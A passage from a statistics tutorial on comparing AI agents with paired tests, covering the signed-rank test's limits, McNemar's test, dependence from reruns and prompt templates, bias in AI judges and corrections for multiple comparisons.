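The most extreme outcome is for one agent to win every item. This happens in two of the 2ⁿ possible sign patterns, one for each agent, so the two-sided p-value cannot be below 2/2ⁿ.

| Non-zero differences | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest p-value | 0.0625 | 0.0313 | 0.0156 | 0.0078 | 0.0039 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |

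With five items, the exact two-sided test cannot reach significance at 0.05, however much better one agent is. Reaching 0.01 takes at least eight items, and more if the researcher corrects for comparing several pairs of agents. Tied items do not count towards these totals, because a difference of zero has no sign. If two agents get the same rubric score on 45 of 50 answers, only five items count, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625.

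The normal approximation does not reflect this limit. For five items that all favour B, it gives p = 0.043 without a continuity correction, a "significant" result that the exact test cannot produce.

### What to do with zeros

Zero differences are common in AI evaluations because two good agents often both get full marks on an item. Wilcoxon recommended discarding them. In 1959, the statistician John Pratt pointed out that this can produce illogical results, and proposed ranking the zeros along with the other differences, then leaving the zeros' ranks out of both sums.

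Pratt's example has thirteen differences: 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17 and −18. If these are B's scores minus A's, discarding the zero gives a two-sided p-value of 0.034 in B's favour. Subtracting half a point from B's score on every item should weaken the evidence for B, but the p-value falls to 0.027. This happens because the zero becomes −0.5, which takes rank 1 and moves all of B's wins up by one rank. Under Pratt's method, the zero already holds rank 1 before the change, so the p-value correctly rises from 0.024 to 0.027.

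SciPy discards zero differences unless the user selects Pratt's method. R has used Pratt's method by default for exact p-values since version 4.6.0 and for approximate ones since version 4.7.0. The same scores can therefore give different p-values in SciPy and R, or in two versions of R.

### What the null hypothesis says

The null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric about zero, so B is as likely to lead by 5 points as to trail by 5, and likewise for every other margin. This is true when the agents are interchangeable, for example when A and B are the same model with the same settings. Rejecting the null hypothesis means that the agents are not interchangeable, but not necessarily that one has a higher average or median.

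The signed-rank test can favour the agent with the lower average score. Suppose that on a twelve-item benchmark, B beats A by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 11 points on eleven items, but loses by 90 on the twelfth. The signed ranks favour B (W+ = 66, W− = 12, p = 0.034), although A's average is 2 points higher. Agents that do slightly better on routine tasks but occasionally fail badly produce this pattern, and a company that pays for the failures would prefer A.

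With enough items, skewed differences can make the signed-rank test reject even when the two agents' average scores are equal. Suppose the differences follow an exponential distribution, shifted so that the mean is zero. The average of two randomly chosen differences is then positive only 41% of the time. The test detects this imbalance, so its rejection rate climbs towards 100% as the number of items grows. The t-test does not have this problem in large samples, because it tests the mean.

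The signed-rank test is also not a test of medians in general, although many textbooks describe it as one. Suppose A wins twelve of 24 items by 1 to 12 points, and B wins the other twelve by 13 to 24 points. Half the differences fall on each side of zero, so the sign test gives p = 1, but the signed-rank test gives about 0.04 because B's wins are larger. SciPy's documentation correctly states the null hypothesis as symmetry about zero, but interprets its example, on the heights of 15 pairs of corn plants, as a result about the median. That interpretation is valid only if the differences are symmetric about their centre, in which case the mean and the median are equal.

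The test also requires that the sizes of the differences be comparable. This is easy to overlook with rubric scores, where people often choose ranks because they don't trust the scale to have equal steps. The signed-rank test subtracts the scores before ranking, so it treats an improvement from 1 to 2 as equal to one from 4 to 5. The sign test avoids this assumption because it uses only which answer was better.

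### How large the difference is

Like the p-value, W+ and W− don't give the size of the difference. For a two-sided test, SciPy reports only the smaller sum, which doesn't show which agent did better. Two other numbers provide this information.

The Hodges-Lehmann estimate is a typical difference between the two agents' scores, in points. To calculate it, the researcher averages every pair of differences, including each difference paired with itself, and takes the median of the results. The ten differences here give 55 averages, with a median of 5.5. The mean difference is higher, at 6.9, because one of the differences is 30.

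The estimate fits the test because both depend on the same averages. When there are no ties or zeros, W− is the number of these averages that are negative. Here three are negative: −2, −1 and their average, −1.5. The sorted averages also give a confidence interval. With ten items, the 95% interval runs from the ninth smallest average to the ninth largest, here 2.0 to 14.5 points. The t-test's interval was 0.6 to 13.2.

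The estimated quantity is the pseudomedian, which the R Project defines as the median of the average of two independent draws from the distribution. It equals the ordinary median if the distribution is symmetric. If the differences are skewed, it can differ from both the median and the mean. Most leaderboards show the mean, so a paper that uses the signed-rank test should report the mean difference as well.

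The rank-biserial correlation measures how one-sided the ranks are:

r = (W+ − W−) / (W+ + W−) = (52 − 3) / 55 = 0.89

The value of r runs from −1, when A wins every item, to 1, when B does. A value of 0.89 means B's advantage was very consistent but not necessarily large, because r would still be 0.89 if every difference were a hundred times smaller.

### How the tests perform on evaluation data

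The most direct evidence on which test to use comes from Arawjo's simulations, which compare the signed-rank test with other tests on the kinds of scores that AI evaluations produce. They cover 14 distributions of continuous scores, from flat to extremely skewed, and 13 distributions of rubric scores.

Arawjo simulated each distribution with benchmark sizes between 20 and 100 items and seven levels of reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the items rather than from noise. The true difference between the conditions was zero, 0.2 or 0.4 standard deviations. Arawjo generated 300 datasets for each combination and applied every test at α = 0.05. A second set of simulations used small samples drawn from real benchmark results. To create cases without a true difference, Arawjo randomly swapped the two conditions' scores on each item.

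Each cell in the table shows the Type I error rate followed by power. A good test has an error rate close to 5% and as much power as possible.

| Test | Continuous, simulated | Rubric, simulated | Continuous, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | 4.8% / 53.7% | 4.1% / 47.2% | 4.6% / 69.6% |
| Paired t-test | 4.9% / 54.2% | 4.7% / 49.2% | 4.7% / 72.9% |
| Sign test | 3.2% / 43.9% | 2.5% / 40.8% | 2.8% / 63.5% |
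| Permutation test | 4.8% / 54.1% | 2.7% / 43.2% | 4.5% / 72.4% |
| Bootstrap | 6.6% / 58.1% | 5.7% / 51.5% | 6.1% / 75.4% |
| Smooth bootstrap | 4.0% / 52.0% | 3.9% / 47.1% | 3.8% / 71.6% |

A permutation test flips the signs of the differences, like the signed-rank test, but keeps their actual sizes. A bootstrap test resamples the observed items with replacement to estimate how much the average difference would vary. The ordinary bootstrap seems to have the most power, but it also gives too many false positives, so the comparison is not fair. The smooth bootstrap adds a little random noise to each draw, which brings the false positive rate below 5% and removes the apparent advantage in power.

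The signed-rank test and the t-test perform almost equally well. None of the distributions is normal, yet the t-test's error rate is 4.9% even with 20 items, for both continuous and rubric scores. The t-test also has slightly more power in all three columns, by 3.3 percentage points on the real data. Non-normal scores are therefore a much weaker reason to abandon the t-test than the usual advice suggests. For both tests, the highest error rate for any single combination of continuous scores was 9.7%. With 300 datasets per combination and hundreds of combinations, chance alone can produce a value that high.

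Arawjo still recommends the signed-rank test for continuous and rubric scores because it is slightly more conservative in small samples, does not assume a particular distribution, and is familiar to researchers in many fields. These are reasonable grounds for using it by default, but they don't show that the t-test fails.

The simulations leave out two situations in which the choice of test matters more. The first is when two agents have equal averages but skewed differences, which can make the signed-rank test misleading. This never happens in the simulations because the two conditions are interchangeable whenever the true difference is zero, so the differences are symmetric. The second is when measurements have no upper limit, as with costs, running times and token counts, whereas the simulated scores are bounded. A few enormous values can make a t-test unreliable while barely affecting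 the ranks.

Similar average power also doesn't mean that the tests agree on a particular dataset. On the ten items, one p-value is almost four times the other, so it still matters to choose the test in advance. (Ten items are fewer than Arawjo would analyse at all. The accompanying software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15.)

With thousands of items and a clear difference, the choice between the Wilcoxon test and the paired t-test hardly matters. *MAMELOSHNLM* (Katz, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) compared how often two language models used words of Hebrew and Aramaic origin when translating 5,287 sentences into Yiddish. Such words made up 4.7% of the content words for one model and 1.6% for the other. The shares per sentence are far from normally distributed, since many sentences contain no such word, but a paired t-test gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶¹, and any sensible paired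 test would lead to the same conclusion.

### Pass/fail scores and McNemar's test

For pass/fail scores, the standard paired test is McNemar's. It uses only the discordant items, which one agent passes and the other fails. Suppose two agents attempt 100 tasks:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 58 | 2 |
| **A fails** | 9 | 31 |

Of 100 tasks, A passes 60 and B passes 67. The agents have the same result on 89 tasks, so those tasks provide no information about which is better. Of the 11 discordant tasks, B alone passes 9 and A alone passes 2. If the agents were equally good, these 11 tasks would split like fair coin flips. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 2, in either direction, is 2 × (1 + 11 + 55)/2,048 = 0.065. This is the exact version of McNemar's test, which is the same calculation as the sign test.

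The exact version is too conservative. With few discordant items, few p-values are possible, and the largest one below 0.05 may be well below it, in which case the true false-positive rate is also well below 5%. The mid-p version reduces this problem by counting only half the probability of the observed split. Here that subtracts 55/2,048 from the two-sided p-value and gives 0.039, which is significant at 0.05.

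Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the mid-p version with four alternatives by calculating error rates and power over all possible outcomes. They concluded that the mid-p and asymptotic versions are better than the exact one, but warned that asymptotic methods often exceed the nominal error rate, while mid-p offers a compromise. *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing clinical AI models, notes that analysts often prefer mid-p for small and moderate samples. The asymptotic version squares the difference between the two discordant counts, divides by their sum and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution. For counts of 9 and 2, it gives 49/11 = 4.45 and p = 0.035.

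Running the signed-rank test on pass/fail scores adds nothing, because every difference is −1, 0 or 1 and the nonzero ones are all the same size. The zeros drop out, and the other eleven differences all get the average rank, 6. W− is then 2 × 6 = 12 and W+ is 9 × 6 = 54, so each is just a number of wins multiplied by six. The exact p-value is 0.065, the same as for the sign test. The normal approximation, adjusted for ties, gives 0.035, the same as the asymptotic McNemar test.

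Arawjo's results for pass/fail scores follow the same pattern:

| Test | Simulated: Type I error / power | Real: Type I error / power |
|---|---|---|
| Exact McNemar, sign and permutation tests | 1.0% / 28.4% | 1.7% / 29.0% |
| McNemar mid-p | 1.9% / 33.2% | 3.2% / 33.5% |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | 2.7% / 35.4% | 3.8% / 34.5% |
| Paired t-test | 2.8% / 36.9% | 4.2% / 35.9% |

The signed-rank and sign tests give different results here. With exact p-values they would agree, so these figures must come from the approximation. The signed-rank test has slightly more power than mid-p and still keeps the average error rate below 5%. Arawjo nevertheless recommends mid-p because the signed-rank test disagreed with the confidence interval that evalstats shows beside it about three times as often as mid-p did, and because readers may object to a rank test on binary data. Neither reason makes the signed-rank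 test invalid for pass/fail scores.

Researchers with finer scores should not convert them to pass/fail before testing. With a pass mark of 35 on the ten-item dataset, B passes eight items and A passes six. Their results differ only on items 1 and 4, so the exact p-value rises from 0.0098 to 0.5.

### Signed ranks on solved and unsolved problems

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) used a paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare prompting strategies on pass/fail scores. The benchmark has 80 programming problems, which models must solve in five deliberately awkward programming languages such as Brainfuck. Each problem is scored 1 if the program passes all six test cases and 0 otherwise. Adding three worked examples to the prompt made no significant difference (p = 0.505). Neither did replacing direct feedback from the language's interpreter with comments from a second model acting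 as a critic (p = 0.803).

Pairing was the right choice, since every strategy was tested on the same problems. But the models failed almost every problem, so few pairs could differ. The published percentages correspond to 26 solved problems without examples and 31 with them, out of 2,000 attempts each across five models and five languages. At most 57 pairs could have a non-zero difference, and only if no problem was solved under both strategies. The largest gain for any one model and language was from two solved problems to seven, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98. Even five extra wins and no losses would give an exact p-value of 0.0625, so that comparison could not have reached significance at the 0.05 level.

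The second p-value, 0.803, is harder to explain. The percentages imply 46 solved problems with interpreter feedback and 30 with the critic. If the test had pooled all the attempts, the p-value would have been below 0.1 even if the two sets of solved problems did not overlap, and smaller if they did. The reported value must therefore come from a narrower comparison or a different way of combining the results. It only weakly supports Sharma and Chopra's conclusion that "the textual critic adds nothing", and the raw counts suggest that the critic did worse than direct feedback.

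### Two separate samples

If the agents answered different items, there are no item-by-item differences, so the signed-rank test does not apply. The Mann-Whitney test, also known as the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, can be used instead. It ranks the scores from both agents together and checks whether one agent's scores tend to rank higher.

The tests' similar names cause mistakes, and so does some software. R provides both tests in one function, which runs the Mann-Whitney test unless the user requests a paired comparison. For agents A and B, forgetting to request pairing changes the p-value from 0.0098 to about 0.68, because the test no longer compares the two agents' scores item by item.

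## What counts as one observation: items, reworded prompts, repeated runs and judges

The signed-rank test does not assume normality, but like the t-test, it assumes that the paired differences are independent. Evaluation data often violate independence, because a spreadsheet may have one row for every run, reworded prompt or rating, so that many rows come from the same item. The software cannot detect this and treats each row as an independent observation.

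### Ten items copied five times

Suppose a researcher runs agents A and B five times on each of the ten items, and each agent gets the same score on an item in every run. The spreadsheet now has 50 differences between A and B, five identical ones for each item.

| | 10 differences | Each copied 5 times |
|---|---|---|
| Mean lead of B | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 95% interval from the t-test | 0.6 to 13.2 | 4.5 to 9.3 |
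| p-value, paired t-test | 0.036 | 0.0000006 |
| p-value, signed-rank test | 0.0098 | 0.00000002 |

The extra rows add no information, yet they make the signed-rank p-value about 500,000 times smaller. The test treats the 50 signs as independent coin flips, but the five copies of an item always have the same sign.

Pass/fail scores have the same problem. In the earlier example with 100 tasks, B alone passed nine and A alone passed two, for an exact p-value of 0.065. Adding one identical rerun doubles these counts to 18 and 4 and lowers the p-value to 0.004. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) points out that adding more identical reruns can make the p-value arbitrarily small. Reruns are common on small benchmarks. In fall 2025, for example, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran each of the 30 problems in AIME25, a mathematics benchmark, ten times.

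Real reruns are rarely identical, so they do add some information. If r is the correlation between the B − A differences from two runs of the same item, then n items with m runs each are worth about

nm / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent differences. For ten items and five runs, this gives 50 when r = 0, about 17 when r = 0.5 and 10 when r = 1.

Counting related observations as independent can change a published conclusion. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026), a paper on scoring rules, reports a signed-rank test on 90 pairs, some of which were two readings of the same trained model. The paper estimates that treating all 90 pairs as independent overstates the sample size roughly tenfold. The differences are significant in that analysis, but not in one that counts only independent experimental settings. The 90-pair analysis was planned in advance, but the paper keeps it only as a warning.

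### Testing at the level of the item

The easiest remedy is to average the runs or rewordings of each item before testing. In the copied dataset, this restores the original ten differences and the p-value of 0.0098. The reruns aren't wasted, because averaging removes noise. If σ²(item) is the variance of B's true lead from item to item, and σ²(run) is the variance of one item's difference from run to run, then

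Var(mean lead) = (σ²(item) + σ²(run)/m) / n

More runs shrink only the second term, while more items shrink both. Extra runs also cannot lower the smallest p-value the signed-rank test can reach.

The researcher can also keep all the rows and permute whole items, flipping the signs of an item's five differences together. This gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sign patterns instead of 2⁵⁰. In the copied data, ten of these patterns give an average lead in either direction at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is again 0.0098.

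A cluster bootstrap follows the same principle by resampling whole items with all their rows. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does this for repeated answers to one question and for questions about the same passage. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each of 30 questions and resampled the 30 questions, not the 180 prompts. This accounts for the dependence between rows, but the bootstrap is still unreliable with very few items. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items because most bootstrap methods make them too narrow.

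Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which adjust for how closely the scores in a group move together. They suit reading tests with several questions per passage and benchmarks that translate each question into many languages. For the 50 copied differences, the ordinary standard error is 1.20 points and the clustered one is about 2.67, close to the 2.81 for the original ten. But clustered standard errors also rely on the central limit theorem, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that the intervals they produce fail on small benchmarks. It proposes a Bayesian model of the clusters instead.

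When groups differ in size, the choice of remedy also affects what the result means. If one passage has twenty questions and another has two, averaging within passages gives both passages the same weight. Resampling whole passages can keep the average per question, which most leaderboards report.

A mixed model describes the dependence explicitly. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), the score of model m on question i in cluster c is

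s = μ + αₘ + u_c + ε

where μ is the overall average, αₘ is the model's ability, u_c is how easy the cluster is, and ε is noise. The model assumes the same degree of dependence in every cluster, whereas Miller's method estimates it directly from the data. For comparing agents, this version is also incomplete. Since u_c is the same for both agents, it cancels in B − A, and the remaining noise looks independent even if B is consistently better on certain clusters. The researcher needs to add a term for each combination of agent and cluster, or fit the model to the differences.

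### New items or new prompt templates

The right unit depends on what the researcher wants to generalise to. Suppose two agents answer 200 items under each of five prompt templates, which gives 1,000 paired differences. These can answer two separate questions:

| Question | Average over | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Would B beat A on new items, with these five templates? | Templates | 200 |
| Would B beat A under new templates, on these 200 items? | Items | 5 |

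Neither analysis has 1,000 observations. Five templates are too few for the signed-rank test to reach significance at 0.05, even if B wins under every one. A benchmark with only one template provides no evidence of how much the result depends on wording.

If the claim covers new items and new templates at once, both sources of variation count. With n items and m templates,

Var(mean lead) = σ²(item)/n + σ²(template)/m + σ²(rest)/(nm)

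where σ²(template) measures how much B's average lead changes from one template to another. If that lead typically varies by 3 points, five templates leave a standard error of at least 3/√5 = 1.3 points, no matter how many items the benchmark has.

When paraphrases are written separately for each question, as in Kaplan's design, each one affects only its own question, so averaging within questions is enough. But a template shared across questions can shift all their scores in the same direction, and then the question averages are no longer independent evidence about new templates.

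### Rewordings that shift every answer

Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, studied this problem in generative surveys, where a language model plays many consumers, called personas, and reacts to two messages. Researchers reword each message several times so that the result does not depend on one phrasing. The personas correspond to benchmark items and the rewordings to prompt templates.

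In their model, persona i has a probability pᵢ of answering "Yes". Rewording j changes this probability on the log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)):

- Message A: logit(pᵢⱼ) = logit(pᵢ) + uⱼ + εᵢⱼ
- Message B: logit(pᵢⱼ) = logit(pᵢ) + β + uⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here β is the true difference between the messages, uⱼ is a shift that affects all personas, and εᵢⱼ is a shift specific to one persona. The parameter ρ is the share of the rewordings' variance that comes from uⱼ. A rewording that makes one persona more likely to say "Yes" tends to do the same to the others when ρ is above zero, but not when ρ = 0.

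Helm and Priebe prove that the sign test gives too many false positives whenever ρ > 0 and there are at least two personas. Shared shifts make the personas' preferences correlated, so the number of personas preferring A has a variance above the N/4 that the test assumes. The proof does not cover the signed-rank test, but they show with data that it also fails.

The equations as printed do not quite support the theorem. They add the same uⱼ and εᵢⱼ to both messages. If β = 0, each persona therefore has the same probability of saying "Yes" to A and to B, and the differences are independent across personas. The argument works if each message has its own rewordings with their own shifts, as in the experiments.

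Those experiments used ten models from the Mistral 3 and Qwen 3 families, each playing 100 shopper personas. Helm and Priebe created a comparison with no true difference by splitting 50 wordings of "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers" in half and treating the halves as competing messages. In some configurations, the sign test and the signed-rank test both found a significant preference more than 80% of the time at α = 0.05. With 50 personas, ten rewordings per message and five answers to each, the sign test's false positive rate was between 31% and 71% for nine of the models, whose estimated ρ ranged from 0.09 to 0.48. The tenth model always answered "Yes", so no test could reject the null hypothesis.

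Adding personas made the problem worse. For Qwen3-14B in the same set-up, the false positive rate rose from 32% with ten personas to 71% with 50. One half of the sneaker phrases really did get more "Yes" answers than the other, and more personas make that small difference easier to detect. The sign test correctly detected a difference between those particular phrases, but the researcher wanted to know about the messages.

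The permutation test uses the rewording as the unit. For each rewording, it averages the difference between the messages over all personas. It then averages these values across rewordings and recalculates that average many times with the signs of the values flipped at random. The p-value is the share of recalculated averages at least as far from zero as the observed one. With 50 personas and ten rewordings, the test gave false positives between 2% and 8% of the time across the nine models.

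With only five rewordings, an exact version of the test cannot reach significance at 0.05, for the same reason that the signed-rank test cannot. Helm and Priebe report that the test detected a preference between sneakers and boots up to 67% of the time at α = 0.05 with five rewordings, which is hard to reconcile with the procedure they describe. They also claim that, for any fixed number of rewordings, power approaches 100% as personas are added, but this cannot hold for an exact test with five. Their practical advice to add more rewordings before more repeated answers is still sound.

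### Seven rubric scores and 250 ratings

*StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of statistical analysis, used a signed-rank test to check whether its AI judge could tell a stronger model from a weaker one. Qwen3-235B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B each wrote reports on three tasks. Gemini 3 Pro scored the reports on seven dimensions, such as structure and innovativeness, and the researchers averaged each dimension over the three tasks. Qwen3-235B had the higher average on all seven (p = 0.016).

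That p-value is 2/2⁷, the smallest possible with seven differences. But all seven scores describe the same three reports from each model, so one good report can raise every score. The test would be appropriate for asking how the models would do on new, independent rubric dimensions. For asking how they would do on new tasks, the comparison has only three observations, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.25. The gap was large, averaging 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge may well be able to separate the models. The benchmark has 30 tasks, and running the comparison on all of them would have provided a proper test.

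Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Time Series Anomalies Like an Expert*, handled a similar problem more carefully. Ten people rated the output of their system, SAGE, and that of three competitors on the same 25 time series. Signed-rank tests on the 250 pairs of rater and series gave p < 0.001 against each competitor. Kang and colleagues warn that these p-values don't account for the dependence among ratings by the same person or among ratings of the same series, so they base their conclusions on the average ratings instead.

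The published averages for each evaluator are enough to redo part of the analysis. Against LLMAD, the closest competitor, nine evaluators preferred SAGE and one rated the systems equally, so the signed-rank p-value is 2/2⁹ = 0.004. Against each of the other two systems, all ten preferred SAGE, and p = 0.002. The preference would therefore probably hold for new evaluators looking at the same 25 series. Testing whether it would hold for new series requires the ratings averaged over evaluators for each series, which the paper does not publish.

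### Bias in AI judges

An AI judge adds a source of error that all the items share. Averaging five of the judge's grades for each answer reduces random variation but doesn't remove any consistent bias. A larger benchmark doesn't remove it either, and makes a biased difference look more significant.

Some judge bias cancels in a paired comparison. If the judge scores every answer half a point too high, B − A is unaffected. Kaplan relies on this when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, since the judge's biases cancel as long as they are the same both times. They do not cancel if the judge rewards a feature that is more common in one agent's answers. For example, a judge that gives higher scores to long answers will favour the more verbose agent on item after item.

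In Arawjo's simulations, judges that agreed well with human raters still produced many false positives, so the agreement figures researchers often cite are not enough to defend a judge. For rubric scores, the false positive rate was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range usually called "almost perfect", and it returned to normal only above 0.99. This held for several common measures, including quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. For pass/fail scores, higher agreement did reduce the risk, but a strongly biased judge with a kappa of 0.81 still had a false positive rate of about 37%.

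Agreement mostly measures whether the judge and the humans separate good answers from bad ones, so a slight preference for one agent barely lowers it. When the judge's scores are noisy, the test is less likely to detect that preference. A more consistent judge agrees better with humans, but its bias is also easier to mistake for a real difference between agents.

Arawjo took 860 real student essays on four topics and averaged the scores of six AI judges. Agreement with human raters on a sample was 0.66, usually called "substantial". A Kruskal-Wallis test on the averaged scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judges had mainly overrated one topic, by 0.15 points on a five-point scale, and averaging six of them had not removed the bias.

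### Correcting a judge with human labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a small sample of human scores to estimate the judge's error and correct for it. People score a random subset of the items, and the judge scores all of them. For the average difference between two agents, the corrected estimate is

human difference on labelled items + λ × (judge difference on unlabelled items − judge difference on labelled items)

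Suppose humans put B ahead by 2 points on 30 labelled items, while the judge puts B ahead by 5 points on those items and by 4 on the other 270. The judge overstates B's lead by 3 points on the labelled items, so with λ = 1 the corrected lead is 2 + (4 − 5) = 1 point. With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human scores and stays at 2 points. The method chooses λ from the data, giving more weight to a judge whose scores closely track the human scores. The standard error includes the uncertainty from having only 30 human labels, which simply subtracting the judge's bias would leave out.

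In the signed-rank test, an item's rank depends on all the other items, so it cannot be corrected on its own. Arawjo instead corrects a number based on the averages of pairs of differences, which also produce the Hodges-Lehmann estimate. This number is the probability that such an average is positive, minus one half, with averages of exactly zero counting half. For agents A and B, 52 of the 55 averages are positive, which gives 52/55 − 0.5 = 0.445. The researcher calculates this number separately from the human differences on the labelled items, the judge's differences on the labelled items and the judge's differences on the unlabelled items, and combines the three with the formula above. The researcher then tests whether the result differs from zero.

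The table gives the average results for the two main paired tests at α = 0.05. Power is for a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

| Test | False positives, raw judge scores | False positives, corrected | Power, human labels only | Power, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-rank | 15.6% | 4.4% | 14.5% | 32.8% |
| Paired t-test | 15.4% | 5.3% | 23.2% | 47.7% |

On real judge data, the uncorrected signed-rank test gave false positives 85.5% of the time. Arawjo deliberately had a different judge score each condition, while most evaluations use the same judge throughout, so this rate overstates the usual risk. Even in this harsh setup, the corrected test gave false positives only 4.3% of the time.

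A biased judge can also hide a real improvement. In a simulated example, new writing instructions improved an assistant's feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but made it shorter, and the judge gave longer answers higher scores. On 60 items, the raw difference was −0.08 points. Correcting the scores with 15 human labels per condition gave an estimate of 1.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

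The correction depends on how researchers collect the labels. They must choose the items at random, and for a paired test they need human scores for both agents on the same items. They also cannot use those items to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge would then look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labelled items per condition and sets a minimum of 15.

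Even a good judge adds less information than the number of its scores suggests. If ρ² is the squared correlation between judge and human scores (unrelated to Helm and Priebe's ρ), the labelled items are worth about

N(labelled) / (1 − ρ²(1 − N(labelled)/N))

human-scored items, where N is the total. With 30 labels, 300 items and ρ² = 0.4, the minimum that Arawjo suggests aiming for, this comes to 47. Having the judge score 3,000 items instead of 300 raises it only to 50.

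## Correcting p-values when many comparisons are made

The signed-rank test compares two agents, but most evaluations include more than two, and researchers often test every pair. Each test adds another chance of a false positive. With k conditions there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so three agents require 3 comparisons and ten require 45. Arawjo's example crosses eight models with five prompt templates, which makes 40 conditions and 780 pairs.

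### How false positives add up

Suppose that all the agents are equally good. Each test then correctly finds nothing with probability 1 − α. If the m tests are independent, all of them find nothing with probability (1 − α)^m. The probability of at least one false positive, known as the family-wise error rate (FWER), is therefore

FWER = 1 − (1 − α)^m

In practice the comparisons are not independent, because agent A's scores enter both B − A and C − A. If A happens to score worse than usual on the items, both B and C look better relative to A than they are. In the ten-item dataset, the correlation between these two sets of differences is 0.43. Correlated tests tend to give false positives together, so a set of them is less likely to contain any than a set of independent tests. The last column of the table shows the rate for all pairs of equally good agents, assuming a large benchmark and the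 same variance and correlation throughout.

| Agents | Pairs | FWER at α = 0.05, independent tests | FWER at α = 0.05, all pairs of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 14% | 12% |
| 5 | 10 | 40% | 29% |
| 10 | 45 | 90% | 63% |

Mandujano Reyes found a similar reduction in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*. In 2,000 simulated evaluations of four equally good models on 400 shared questions, the six uncorrected tests gave at least one false positive 19.2% of the time, compared with 26.5% for six independent tests. The rate is lower because some comparisons share a model, and it would be about the same if each model had answered a different set of questions.

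Shared items add further correlation when some conditions closely resemble each other. In the grid of models and templates, a model tends to fail the same items under every template, so its lead over another model under one template predicts its lead under the others well.

The FWER cannot exceed mα, however the tests are correlated, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Using α = 0.01 for every test therefore keeps the FWER at or below 5% for up to five comparisons, but does not guarantee this for 45.

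### Which tests form a family

Every correction depends on m, the number of tests, so the researcher has to decide which tests to count together. Statisticians call such a set a family, and they disagree about how to define one.

*A Practitioner's Guide to Multiple Testing Error Rates* (2013) retells a story by the statistician John Tukey about why the number of tests matters. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is pleased that 11 are significant at the 0.05 level, but a senior researcher points out that chance alone would produce about 12.5.

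Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, argues that researchers often correct p-values when they shouldn't. The claim that at least one of several differences exists needs a correction, because any significant result would support it. But a claim about A and B alone depends on one test, whose false-positive rate stays at 5% however many other tests the researcher runs.

Rubin's arithmetic is right, and the argument works well for a comparison chosen in advance, such as a new agent against the one it will replace, but less well for a leaderboard. If a researcher runs 45 tests and puts only the two significant ones in the abstract, readers see results selected for being significant. Both could easily be false positives, even though each test had an error rate of 5%.

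*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) separates these cases by defining a family as "a set of tests among which one could have chosen a winner". The paper corrects for multiple comparisons when it compares many interventions with the same baseline, but leaves its main comparison uncorrected because that was a single hypothesis fixed in advance.

The choice of family can change whether a result is significant. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examines a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. One of the paper's findings was significant when the family included only the primary hypotheses, but not when it included all the paper's tests. The paper uses the narrower family because the wider one treats replications and robustness checks as new claims. This is reasonable, but someone who already knows both outcomes can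 usually find a reason to choose the family that gives the more favourable one.

*Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) discusses this freedom and also notes that leaving non-significant comparisons out of a paper makes the correction for the rest less strict. Researchers can avoid both problems by defining the family before they see the scores and counting every test they run. It also helps to report the size of each family and both raw and corrected p-values, as in *More Than Just Style* (2026), a personality benchmark for language models. Readers who prefer another grouping can then redo the correction.

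A narrower research question sometimes justifies a smaller family of comparisons. Testing one new agent against nine existing ones takes 9 comparisons, rather than the 45 needed to compare all ten agents with each other. Most of the 780 pairs in the grid differ in both model and template, and few people would want to test those. If the question is which model is best on average over the five templates, there are only 28 comparisons.

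### Bonferroni, Holm and Shaffer

In the ten-item dataset, the signed-rank p-values are 0.0020 for agent A against C, 0.0098 for A against B and 0.084 for B against C. Several methods can adjust these p-values, and the researcher then compares the adjusted values with the original α.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, m, and caps the result at 1. This keeps the FWER at or below α because each test has a false-positive rate of at most α/m, and the m rates sum to at most α.

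Holm's procedure, published in 1979, is less strict after the first step:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply the smallest by m, the next by m − 1, and so on, until the largest is multiplied by 1.
3. If a result is smaller than the one before it, raise it to the same value.

Holm's procedure, like Bonferroni's, keeps the FWER at or below α. Suppose m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true. When the procedure reaches the first true one in the sorted list, it has passed at most m − m₀ false ones, so the multiplier is still at least m₀. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the m₀ true null hypotheses to have a p-value of α/m₀ or less, which has probability at most α.

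Shaffer's procedure also uses the logical relations between pairwise comparisons. If A and C differ, B can equal at most one of them. Once the equality of A and C is rejected, the multiplier for the second p-value is therefore 1 instead of 2.

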